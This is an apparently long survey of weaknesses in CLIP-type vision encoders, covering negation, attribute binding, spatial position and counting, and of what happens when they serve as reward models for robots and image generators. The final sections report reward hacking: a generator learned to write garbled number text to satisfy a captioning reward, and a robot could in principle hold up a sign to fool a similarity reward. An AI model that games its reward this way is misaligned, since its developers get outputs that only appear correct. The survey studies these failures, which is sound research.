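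Random guessing would have given 25%, so the errors must be systematic. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and no dog. The correct caption is "This image does not include a dog", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a cat". If the word "not" hardly changes the text embedding, the wrong caption scores higher because the picture contains a cat. Increasing the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help.

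NegBench also includes a retrieval task, where the model must find the right photograph for a caption such as "a beach with no people". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that many photographs may fit such a caption, but the benchmark accepts only one. CLIP's first choice was the accepted photograph 24% of the time. When they had a large multimodal model judge the results instead, CLIP's first choice was right about 40% of the time. However, this more lenient measure can give CLIP credit for a photograph that fits the rest of the caption and lacks the unwanted object only by luck.

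Sammani and colleagues also looked for a direction in CLIP's text encoder that corresponds to negation. A linear probe on an intermediate layer distinguished negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy, so the encoder's internal vectors do contain information about negation. Shifting those vectors along the probe's direction raised the share of correct first results on short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%.

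For a reward model, this failure to handle negation matters mainly if the developer writes the reward as a sentence. With the prompt "a table with no knife on it", the model may well give a higher reward when there is a knife on the table. A head trained on labelled pictures of tables with and without knives doesn't have to process the word "no".

### Written words that override the object

CLIP's image encoder also responds to writing in a picture, and the writing can outweigh the object. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod even though the apple was still clearly visible.

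Unlike the failures above, this one occurs because the encoder represents the written word too well. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so the training objective probably rewards treating a written word as evidence for the thing it names. If a robot's reward is the similarity between an image and a sentence, the robot could in principle exploit this by holding up a sign that describes the goal. The low scores for text in the table above do not contradict the demonstration, because matching two pictures that differ in their written text requires a finer distinction than responding to one prominent word.

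### Why training leaves these distinctions weak

CLIP-type encoders may blur differences in position and negation because their training captions seldom mention either. People describe what they see in a photograph and rarely write captions like "a dog not on the grass". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain negation.

A second explanation is that the contrastive loss barely penalizes an encoder for ignoring these distinctions. Suppose that one caption in 1,000 has a twin in its batch with the same words in a different order. An encoder that gives both captions the same score, and handles everything else perfectly, has a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) on those items and nearly zero on the rest. Failing to represent word order therefore adds only about 0.0007 to the average loss, so almost any other improvement would lower the loss more.

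To test this explanation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took two standard retrieval datasets and either shuffled the words of every caption or cut every image into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched captions to images almost as well as they did with the originals. Since the contrastive loss is also a matching task, an encoder can do well on it while mostly ignoring word order and image layout. When they fine-tuned CLIP with word-swapped captions added to each batch, its score on ARO's relations rose from 63% to 81%.

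The rarity of negated captions in CLIP's training data probably doesn't fully explain its trouble with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic negated captions. In later tests reported in *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025), the fine-tuned model got 33.2% on negated questions about COCO photographs, up from 6.6% for the original CLIP but only a little above chance.

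The third explanation is that a single vector must represent the whole scene. If the embedding of a picture with k objects is the normalized sum of k orthogonal unit vectors, one per object, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in practice. Once a photograph contained more than about six to eight labelled objects, its embedding was no closer to their labels than the embedding of random noise.

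### Is the problem built into the geometry?

Kang and colleagues argue that no training could fix the problem. In their simplified world, there are a limited number of distinct objects, each with one representative image and one text. The encoders map every input to a unit vector at the best possible position, and the score is the cosine similarity. They set out conditions for an ideal embedding space, covering basic content, binding, spatial relations and negation, and argue that a space that meets the condition for basic content cannot meet any of the others.

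The argument about binding has three steps. Let i(x) be the embedding of an image of object x, and t(a) the embedding of the word for attribute a.

1. An image of x and y should be close to both objects and far from all others. Maximizing the sum of the wanted similarities minus the unwanted ones puts it in the direction of i(x) + i(y).
2. An attribute should shift an object's embedding only slightly, towards the attribute's word, so i(x with a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a). The number p is the same for both objects if the attribute is equally typical of both.
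3. An image of x with attribute a and y with attribute b then has an embedding in the direction of (1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b).

Swapping the attributes leaves this last sum unchanged, so a red car with a black ball gets the same embedding as a black car with a red ball. By the argument about level sets, no head could separate them.

The argument's weak point is its first step. The condition for basic content is a list of inequalities, such as that a picture of a car must be closer to "car" than to "ball". Many positions besides the one that maximizes the sum satisfy them. If the first embedding moved slightly in some new direction and the second moved slightly the opposite way, the two would differ, and for a small enough shift all the inequalities would still hold. The argument therefore shows that one natural way of combining objects loses binding, the information about which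 attribute belongs to which object, but not that every single-vector encoder must lose it. When Kang and colleagues added random noise to the attribute shifts, the cosine between the two embeddings stayed close to 1. The embeddings were then nearly identical, but a trained head may be able to separate them.

Their spatial argument has a similar gap. It uses three images, the first of which shares an object's location with the second and a spatial relation with the third, so it should be closer than average to both. In the derivation, each image moves towards its true captions and away from its false ones. This pushes the second and third images in exactly opposite directions, and the first cannot be close to both. The conflict would disappear if false captions had no effect.

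For negation, they derive that the embedding of "not x" must be the exact opposite of the embedding of "x". Reversing two vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so this violates their condition that "not x" and "not y" be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are. A reward does not need to meet that condition, because it only has to score pictures without x above pictures with x, and the reversed vector does this.

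A separate proof by Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also fails. It is meant to show that no vector can score every picture without a cat above every picture with one by a fixed margin, but it shows only that the cut-off between the two groups cannot be positive. A negative cut-off would work. With the "cat" vector reversed, unrelated pictures score about zero and pictures of cats score below zero. A linear head can get the same result by reversing the signs of its weights.

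The assumptions that matter most for a developer are that each image has only one vector and that the score is a cosine. A trained head on the pooled embedding replaces the cosine but still uses one vector per image, so it would be unable to distinguish two images with identical embeddings. A readout that uses the patch tokens drops both assumptions. Kang and colleagues built one that compares every patch with every word and passes the resulting table to a small trained network. It raised the What'sUp score from 30.5% to as much as 63.7% on the same frozen CLIP.

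### Where newer encoders stand

SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP, adds training objectives that use only images. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested it on the COCO questions in NegBench and measured an accuracy of 29.8% overall and 9.2% on the negated questions. The original CLIP scored 39.2% and 6.6%, and AIMV2, another recent encoder, scored 33.5% and 16.6%. So newer training methods have not solved negation under the standard readout. Much of the problem seems to lie in that readout, because splitting each caption into a wanted and an unwanted part and combining their embeddings raised SigLIP 2's accuracy to 63.6% without changing its weights.

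In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 image encoders on a harder spatial problem. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four views of a virtual room from different camera positions, and the task is to find the one view in which they changed the room, for example by moving an object or swapping two. People scored 83.3%, and the strongest multimodal model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 39.7%. The researchers took each encoder's answer to be the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When two objects were swapped, no encoder scored above 9.9%, while people scored 97%.

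The 17 encoders included CLIP models, image classifiers and DINOv2 models, and the two best results came from CLIP. Training on images without captions was therefore no advantage here, even though Tong and colleagues used DINOv2 as their reference for what CLIP misses. But the readout is very crude, so an encoder could represent the position of every object and still fail. A change of camera position can alter a picture far more than swapping two objects does, and the researchers deliberately included unchanged views that look different from the rest.

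SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 were not among the 17. DINOv3 learns from images alone, so applying caption tests such as ARO and NegBench to it requires adding a text encoder, which would affect the result.

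## Is the missing information absent, or present and not read out?

When CLIP fails a caption test, either the image encoder lost the distinction or the similarity score does not reflect it. The first problem takes much more work to fix, because the developer needs a different encoder or another sensor. For the second, a new head on the same embeddings may be enough.

### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another, is of little help here because it treats any difference, however small, as usable. An encoder that gives every picture a slightly different vector preserves all the information by this measure, even if nobody could train a head to extract it.

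Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Take a class V of heads, such as all linear heads, each of which turns an embedding X into probabilities for a label Y. A head's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest loss that any head in V achieves, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without access to the embedding. The usable information, which they call V-information, is

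I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. For a smaller class it is usually lower.

For example, suppose every picture shows a cube and a sphere side by side, one red and one blue. The embedding has two numbers. The first, c, is +1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue. The second, s, is +1 if the left object is the cube and −1 if it is the sphere. The cube is then red exactly when c × s = +1. If all four arrangements are equally common, the best linear head always gives each color a probability of 50%, so linear heads have 0 bits of usable information about the cube's color. A head that can multiply the two numbers is always right and has 1 bit. If the encoder also output the product c × s, linear heads would have 1 bit too. Further processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase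 mutual information.

When a similarity score misses a distinction, there are four possibilities:

- The information is gone from every layer and token, as when shrinking a photograph erases small print before the encoder receives it.
- Pooling removed the information, but the patch tokens still contain it.
- The pooled embedding contains the information in a form that linear heads can't use, like the cube's color in the example.
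- A linear head could extract the information from the image embedding, but the text embeddings vary in unrelated directions, so comparing the image with a sentence does not reveal it.

The table shows which readouts can work in each case.

| Where the information is | Similarity to a sentence | Linear head on pooled embedding | Larger head on pooled embedding | Readout from patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
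| Nowhere | No | No | No | No |
| Patch tokens only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pooled embedding, not linearly readable | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Pooled embedding, misaligned with the text | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Similarity fails in every row of the table, so a developer cannot determine from a low caption benchmark score which case applies. The table also simplifies how real encoders behave, because a property that is easy to extract from simple pictures can be hard to extract from crowded ones.

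### Binding in the pooled embedding

The best evidence for misalignment concerns binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on three sets of synthetic pictures, with two objects in each picture. CLEVR has colored geometric shapes, and PUG:SPAR has animals. An object's position in PUG:SPAR gives away its attribute, so they made a third set, PUG:SPARE, without that shortcut. CLIP had to choose between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE. Guessing would give 50%.

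They then left out the captions and trained a separate linear probe on the frozen image embeddings for each kind of object, so the cube probe had to predict the cube's color. On test pictures with combinations that were not in the training pictures, the probes were right 96%, 99% and 95% of the time. Similar probes on the text embeddings scored 99 to 100%.

On two of the sets, the probes chose among eight attributes, so random guessing would score about 12%. Comparing the probes with that baseline overstates the evidence for binding, because a probe that detects which two colors are in the picture, but not which one the cube has, is already right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore included a bag-of-words control. They trained new encoders only to report which attributes were present, and fitted the same probes to them. These probes scored 66% on images and 85% on text. Both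 scores are above 50%, probably because nothing in the training forced the encoders to discard binding. CLIP's image result of 96% is still far above the control's 66%, but its margin on text is smaller.

A second experiment used visual search. A linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone identified the target. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's comparison with captions stayed at chance. Naming each object's color was harder in crowded scenes. The accuracy of the image probes on CLEVR pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% as more were added.

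These results conflict with the derivation by Kang and colleagues, in which swapping two objects' attributes leaves the image embedding unchanged. At least in simple scenes, CLIP's single vector does encode which attributes belong to which object, so CLIP fails the caption test for another reason. The probes show that the two image embeddings differ by a non-negligible amount, i₀ − i₁, as do the two caption embeddings, t₀ − t₁. The matching condition from the Winoground test, (i₀ − i₁) · (t₀ − t₁) > 0, must therefore fail because these differences point in largely unrelated directions. Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the weights of the image and text probes, which had a cosine similarity between 0.09 and 0.20.

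To correct the misalignment, they multiplied every text embedding by a trained matrix A and left both encoders frozen. The condition becomes

(i₀ − i₁) · A(t₀ − t₁) > 0.

If either difference were zero, no matrix could satisfy this. Training the matrix A, which has about 590,000 entries, with attribute-swapped captions as wrong answers raised accuracy to 95%, 97% and 94% on the three sets. It also raised the cosine between the two sets of probe weights to between 0.65 and 0.78.

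The results on ordinary photographs are less clear. After training on captioned photographs, the matrix raised CLIP's score on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, and on its attributes from 63% to 69%. Fine-tuning all of CLIP gave 81% and 71%. The matrix therefore did about as well as fine-tuning, but neither method made attribute binding reliable. Some of the gain may not depend on the images, because a matrix trained on swapped captions could learn to give ARO's absurd captions low scores whatever the image shows. This shortcut wouldn't work on the synthetic sets, where a swapped caption is just as plausible as the original.

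As with negation, the misalignment matters for a reward that a developer writes as a sentence, but not for a trained head.

### Position in the patch tokens

Position is a harder case than binding. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's trained heads could recover left and right from pooled embeddings, but not always reliably. Much more positional information seems to remain in the patch tokens.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives patch tokens from the same frozen CLIP image encoder. They used pairs of photographs from What'sUp that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. Random guessing would get 25%. CLIP was right on 49% of individual photographs, which implies that it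 chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs, so its score depended much more on the caption than on the picture.

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, its use of patch tokens and its language model, and any of these could explain the gap. Li, Koh and Du tested them separately. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the image encoder frozen, left its accuracy at 1.9%. Adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped as wrong answers lowered it to 1.0%. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 twice with a method that needs fewer computing resources, once with the patch tokens and once with only the token that CLIP uses for its pooled embedding. The version with patch tokens got 68.9% of the pairs right, and the single-token version got 8.7%.

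However, patch tokens alone were not enough. A CLIP-like scorer that combined the patch tokens into one vector got 9.7% of pairs right. Adding a signal for each token's place in the grid raised accuracy to 22.3%, still below chance, and a stronger text encoder lowered it.

The pooled token may still contain information about left and right, despite the fall to 8.7%. The retrained model learned from general questions about pictures, so it may never have learned to use a faint signal that a head trained specifically on left and right can detect. The same token can contain usable information for one class of models and almost none for another.

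Li, Koh and Du also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that outputs one vector per image, and scored captions by cosine similarity, as with CLIP. When the prompt included a question about the picture, this encoder got 95.1% of the left/right pairs right. When the prompt only asked the model to represent the image, it got none right. So a single vector scored by cosine similarity can distinguish left from right if the network has the question when it computes the vector. Developers lose this advantage if they compute image embeddings once and reuse them for every purpose. A reward head on a language model can still benefit from it, at least in principle, if the model processes the image and the instructions together.

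A fixed rule can also extract position from the patch tokens, without any training. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) first proves that some scoring rules cannot distinguish "a mug left of a plate" from "a plate left of a mug", whatever the encoder has learned. This holds for any rule that treats the caption as an unordered collection of separately encoded words, because both captions contain the same words. It also holds for any rule that relates image regions only by symmetric quantities such as distance, which is the same in both directions.

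The proof for symmetric quantities is short. Let the matrix M hold the relations between the image regions matched to each word, and let B hold the relations that the caption states. The score is the trace of MB, and reversing the caption's relation replaces B with its transpose Bᵀ. If M is symmetric,

tr(MB) = tr((MB)ᵀ) = tr(BᵀM) = tr(MBᵀ),

so both captions get the same score. CLIP's standard score is not covered by these proofs, because it encodes each caption as a whole and gives the two versions different scores. The difference just has little to do with the picture.

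The proposed alternative, called ADR, works in three steps:

1. Encode each content word separately and compare it with every patch token, which gives a map of where the word's object seems to be.
2. Compute the center of each map from the known places of the patches in the grid.
3. Subtract one center from the other along the direction that the caption names.

If the mug's center is 0.3 of the way across the picture and the plate's is 0.7, "mug left of plate" scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and "plate left of mug" scores −0.4. A developer who wants the mug on the left could reward a positive score for the first caption.

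The table compares CLIP's similarity score with ADR on the same frozen encoder. In the last column, every caption comes with an unrelated picture, to check whether the answer can be guessed from the captions alone. Chance is 25% for What'sUp-A and 50% for the other sets.

| Test set | CLIP similarity | ADR | ADR, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, left/right | 49.6% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
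| COCO-spatial | 45.3% | 92.3% | 51.7% |
| What'sUp-B | 53.7% | 93.2% | 52.3% |
| VSR, horizontal relations | 53.9% | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| What'sUp-A | 27.0% | 31.6% | 25.7% |

The control with unrelated pictures matters because language models can do well on some benchmarks without using the image. On a test of who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right pictures and 88.5% with unrelated ones.

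The version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on word-swapped captions still scored only 50.3% on the Visual Genome left/right questions by similarity, but it scored 89.1% with ADR. The readout also matters for much larger models. Qwen3.6, a recent open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 74.8% on these questions when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and 89.7% when it answered in text. ADR on SigLIP 2 used about 6% as much computation as those text answers.

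ADR takes the coordinates from the grid and the geometry from the rule, not from the encoder. Its success shows that the patch tokens contain enough information to locate the objects, but it is not evidence that the pooled embedding contains position. ADR also needs a caption that names two objects and a direction, so it does not extend to harms that are hard to describe in those terms.

Encoder failures and readout failures can be hard to tell apart. On What'sUp-A, some of what looked like an encoder failure was another readout failure. ADR barely beat chance with CLIP but reached 74.3% with SigLIP 2, and *Readout Blindness* reports that SigLIP 2 failed less often to locate the objects. These results suggest a weakness in CLIP's encoder. But the standard version of ADR also makes the words in a caption compete for each patch, which can lower accuracy when objects differ in size. A variant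 that locates each word independently raised CLIP's score to 41.2% and that of DFN5B, another CLIP-type encoder, from 27.0% to 63.2%.

### Language models that don't use what they receive

A model with access to every patch token can still give the wrong answer when the information is there. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tests models on pictures without recognizable objects, so that they cannot guess from what usually goes where. Each picture shows a pattern of blue dots and a red copy that is shifted, scaled or rotated. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models scored 47 to 52%, close to chance. Three closed models, including GPT-5.4, scored 77 to 83%, and untrained people scored 84 to 94% on most kinds of question.

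Gazak and colleagues trained linear probes at successive stages to find where the open models went wrong. In five frozen image encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, probes on the best layer identified the direction of the change 83 to 85% of the time. Inside the language models, probes at the position where the answer appears scored 80 to 86%, even in the last layer. The information was therefore still present at the end, but the models chose between words such as "left" and "right" almost at random. When they were wrong, the correct word usually ranked second.

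The comparison itself was not too difficult for these models. When LLaVA-NeXT received the dots' coordinates as text, its accuracy on the simplest yes-or-no questions rose from 47% to 89%.

Training on 1,000 examples largely repaired the failure. Adjusting only the middle layers of the language model recovered 96 to 102% of the gain from adjusting all of it, while adjusting only the last layers recovered at most 17%. Probe accuracy in the image encoders changed by less than one percentage point, so the training must have improved how the models used the visual information rather than the information itself. The repair was narrow, since new color schemes lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points in three of the four models.

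Rotation was an exception, and here the image encoder may well be part of the problem. The encoder probes scored 97 to 100% on shifts and changes of scale but only 57 to 78% on rotations, and Qwen2.5-VL was still at chance after 1,000 examples of rotation alone.

Several studies find a similar gap in counting. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, gave four open models pictures of one to nine objects and trained probes on the language model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt. Most types of probe recovered the true count with a score above 80%, and nearly perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, gave the right count only 24 to 30% of the time on the synthetic pictures. Any information about the picture at that point must have passed through the image encoder, so the encoder cannot have lost the count. (It may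 have reached the language model through the patch tokens, so this doesn't show that a pooled embedding would contain it.)

El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes to predict the count the model would output. These probes relied on directions that overlapped only partly with those for the true count. To test whether the directions affect the answer, they shifted InternVL2-1B's internal vector away from the direction for its wrong answer and towards the direction for the right one. On one dataset, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random shifts did not help. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on these directions, but the method can't be used to correct the model in practice because choosing the shift requires knowing the correct count.

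Their practical method uses a probe to predict when the model's answer is wrong, then tells the model so and asks again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 points in the best case. Asking again every time, whatever the probe predicted, worked about as well there, but asking every time lowered accuracy in some other cases.

Two other papers support the finding that visual features contain counts. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used synthetic pictures of Go boards and found that linear probes could still extract quantities from the image encoders well beyond the range of the training data. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found count information in individual visual features.

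*Hidden in plain sight* (2025), by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, reports the same kind of failure across a range of visual tasks. The vision-language models answered much less accurately than their image encoders' features allow. A vision-language judge may therefore do worse than a small head on the same image encoder, even though the judge takes more compute to run.

Some wrong answers have little to do with vision. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four models on factual questions about pictures, such as where an insect species is native. They first checked whether the model could recognize the subject. When it recognized the subject but answered wrongly, they asked again with the subject's name in the question.

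The models failed to recognize the subject in 6 to 26% of questions about plants and animals. In another 13 to 21%, they recognized it but could answer only when the question named it. In 51 to 64%, they recognized it but could not answer even when the question named it. A better image encoder would not help with that last group. A safety judge that must decide whether a plant in a picture is poisonous may likewise lack a fact about the plant. Even a failure to recognize the subject does not prove that the encoder lost information, since the language model may never have learned the subject's name.

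### Which failures does each explanation cover?

The most direct test of the readout explanation is to change the readout while keeping the encoder fixed. This raised accuracy from about chance to 90% or more for binding in two-object scenes and for left and right in most photographs, so the encoder cannot be the main cause of those failures. The readout explanation also fits counting small numbers of objects and judging simple shifts, if the readout can access the patch tokens. It accounts for part of the trouble with negation too, since Sammani and colleagues used a probe to detect negation in CLIP's text encoder.

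The evidence for the encoder explanation is strongest when many readouts fail or when a different encoder does better with the same readout. Examples include the weak probe results for rotation, the decline of binding in crowded scenes, and part of the gap between CLIP and SigLIP 2 on What'sUp-A. The encoder explanation is certain if preprocessing has erased the detail.

In the CLIP-blind pairs of Tong and colleagues, some of the missing information seems to be absent and some present but not read out. On their MMVP-VLM benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 got 49.6% of the pairs right, against 20.7% for CLIP with the same image encoder. The encoder therefore kept more information than the high similarity between its embeddings suggested, but LLaVA-1.5 still failed on about half of the pairs. Li, Koh and Du found that giving more weight to the image when generating answers improved LLaVA-1.5 by about 6%,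 roughly as much as adding tokens from a second encoder, so not all of the remaining errors are due to CLIP's encoder.

It is easier to show that information is present than that it is absent. A probe that succeeds without relying on a shortcut shows that the information is present. A failed probe is weaker evidence of absence because a larger head or more training examples might have succeeded, so "absent" usually means that nobody has found a readout that works.

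Whether a reward model can use information in a frozen encoder's output depends on the kind of readout the developer has chosen. LLaVA-1.5's success with patch tokens does not show that a linear head on a pooled embedding can recover the same information.

A reward head may fail to use information that a probe can read from the same embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes learned from labels for the exact property under test, whereas a reward head usually learns from general preferences. If no training pair depends on which object is red, nothing in the loss trains the head to track binding, even though a probe could be right 96% of the time. The developer would need training pairs in which the property decides which output is better, because neither a better encoder nor a larger head would fix the problem.

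## What happens when an agent or an image generator is trained on such a reward?

A reward with a blind spot can affect training in three ways. The policy may learn nothing because the score gives it no useful direction. It may learn only the parts of the task that the score measures. Or it may learn harmful behavior because that raises the score. Researchers have observed all three in experiments with simulated robots and image generators.

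### Robots that learn from a sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid robot to hold eight poses, using only CLIP's similarity score between an image of the robot and a text prompt as the reward. For each pose, one of the researchers watched 100 episodes of the best-scoring robot and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every episode for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes for hands on hips, and never for crossed arms or standing on one leg.

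The humanoid's failure to stand on one leg is weak evidence about CLIP, because its round feet may make the pose physically impossible. The hands-on-hips and crossed-arms cases may be examples of indifference, because both poses look much like ordinary standing. If CLIP scores them about the same as standing, the humanoid is still rewarded for getting up but gains almost no reward by moving its arms.

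A plain similarity score also responds to things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce this, Rocamonde and colleagues introduced goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second prompt for the neutral state, e.g., "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the unit-length embeddings of the goal prompt and the baseline prompt, and s that of the current picture. The reward is

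R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where p is the point closest to s on the line through b and g, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the squared distance is 2 − 2 s·g, so the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity s·g. With α = 1, only the picture's position along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling" matters.

Expanding the square shows that, for any α, the reward depends on the picture only through the similarities s·g and s·b. Regularization can therefore suppress irrelevant variation, but it can't make the reward respond to a difference in the robot's arms that changes neither similarity. In the experiments, it brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, especially for smaller CLIP models. It did not fix the three failed poses, and α above 0.2 made them worse.

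The size of the encoder mattered a great deal. With three smaller CLIP models the robot never learned to kneel, and with the largest public one it succeeded every time. The smaller models' scores were not useless, however. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled pictures as kneeling or not kneeling and computed the correlation between label and reward,

ρ = √(q(1 − q)) × (m₁ − m₀)/σ,

where q is the share of kneeling pictures, m₁ and m₀ are the average rewards with and without kneeling, and σ is the standard deviation of all the rewards. If half the pictures show kneeling and the averages are one standard deviation apart, ρ is 0.5. Agreement with the labels improved smoothly with model size, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A developer who measures only this agreement can't easily predict whether training will work. The labelled pictures also came from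 a robot trained with the largest model, so they may not resemble the states that the other robots reached.

The simulation's appearance also affected the results. In the simulator's default colors, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car up a mountain, training failed with the default line drawing but succeeded in every episode after the researchers added textures to the car and the mountain. Each task stayed the same when its appearance changed, so these failures came from the way CLIP handled unfamiliar pictures.

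### A grid world where nothing worked

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method, including the baseline prompt, to MiniGrid, a set of puzzles drawn in flat colored shapes. The agent is a red triangle that must, for example, fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. The prompts explained what the shapes stood for, but the agents made no progress on any of the puzzles, which is the clearest case of a missing learning signal.

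The researchers suspect that CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and the abstract pictures caused the poor result. The prompts may also have contributed. One described an agent that "has picked up both keys, opened both doors", but a single picture shows the current state better than the events that led to it. The appendix reporting the experiment doesn't give the size of the CLIP model, so a larger one might have done better.

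These puzzles are also hard to learn for reasons unrelated to CLIP. On at least two of them, an agent rewarded only for finishing made no progress either. *ARM-FM* proposes having a language model write a program that checks the simulator's internal state for milestones. For the simplest puzzle, the program gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and subtracts the 0.2 if the agent drops the key too early. Agents trained this way solved the puzzles, so the CLIP reward had failed to provide a usable measure of progress.

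### CLIP as a progress signal

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, got a useful progress signal from a much smaller CLIP model than the one that kneeling required. They scored each picture by

Φ = 0.7 × cos(picture, goal sentence) − 0.3 × cos(picture, first picture),

so the score rises as the scene comes to resemble the goal and as it departs from the starting state.

The first test of the score involved no training. It used pictures taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion in six successful episodes of five robot tasks. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one picture to the next, and it was higher at the end than at the start in all six episodes. It rose at every step in only two episodes. Coin flips would get 13 or more of 18 steps right about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence. A slower method, in which a vision-language model describes the picture and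 a second program compares the description with the goal, got 12 steps right.

The second term of the formula probably accounts for some of the success. The first picture has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so it gets the largest possible penalty, and any visible change reduces that penalty. The score could rise when the robot knocks something over, even if the robot is no nearer to its goal. All the test pictures came from successful episodes, so the test could not reveal this.

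Zhang and colleagues trained with the signal added to a hand-written reward that already defined the task. A four-legged robot learning to walk to a target succeeded more often and trained more stably than with the hand-written reward alone. This setup demands less of CLIP than the humanoid and MiniGrid experiments did, because the hand-written reward can correct many of CLIP's mistakes.

Even as a progress signal, CLIP did worst with small objects. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the peg is about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input image and fits inside a single tile of 32 by 32 pixels. The score changed much less during this task than when a robot opened a drawer.

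The three sets of experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but CLIP rewards tended to work when the goal changed a large part of the picture, the picture looked fairly realistic, and a single frame showed whether the robot had reached the goal. None of the papers trained a head on the embeddings of the failed tasks, so it is unclear whether the embeddings lacked information about the crossed arms and the grid puzzles or similarity to a sentence was a poor way to extract it.

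### Image generators and the aesthetic predictor

A reward can fail in more ways when it is used to train an image generator, because the generator can change almost anything in a picture. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each step as an action and gave a reward for the finished picture. Training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

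One of the rewards Black and colleagues used was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear head on CLIP embeddings. Its developers fitted the head to 176,000 human ratings on a 1-to-10 scale, and most of the top-rated images were artwork. When Black and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion on this reward, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts, its pictures changed from natural-looking images to stylized drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63.

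This may not be a failure, since the prompts did not ask for photographs and people may well like the drawings. But the head scores the picture without access to the prompt, so it would also push images toward drawings when the prompt asks for a photograph. It rewards whatever correlated with high ratings in its training data, including an artistic style the prompt did not request.

### Eight turtles and the word "six"

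For another reward, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each picture, and a separate program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This often worked well. After training, the generator drew animals playing chess or washing dishes much more faithfully. It also improved on "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn successfully. Such a prompt provides no learning signal on its own, but the researchers trained on many combinations of animals and activities at once, and improvement on some carried over to others.

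The reward failed when prompts asked for a specific number of animals. The generator learned to write garbled text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

The cause is the same weakness that made CLIP classify an apple with a note on it as an iPod. LLaVA, which relies on CLIP's image encoder, treated the written word as evidence of the number even though it had access to the patch tokens. The picture shows two of the three outcomes together. The reward depended little on the actual number of turtles, and the generator gradually began adding text because that raised its score. Black and colleagues show examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

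They had no general method to prevent such overoptimization. For each run, they looked through the saved versions of the model and picked the last one saved before the pictures began to deteriorate.

### A blind spot that different rewards share

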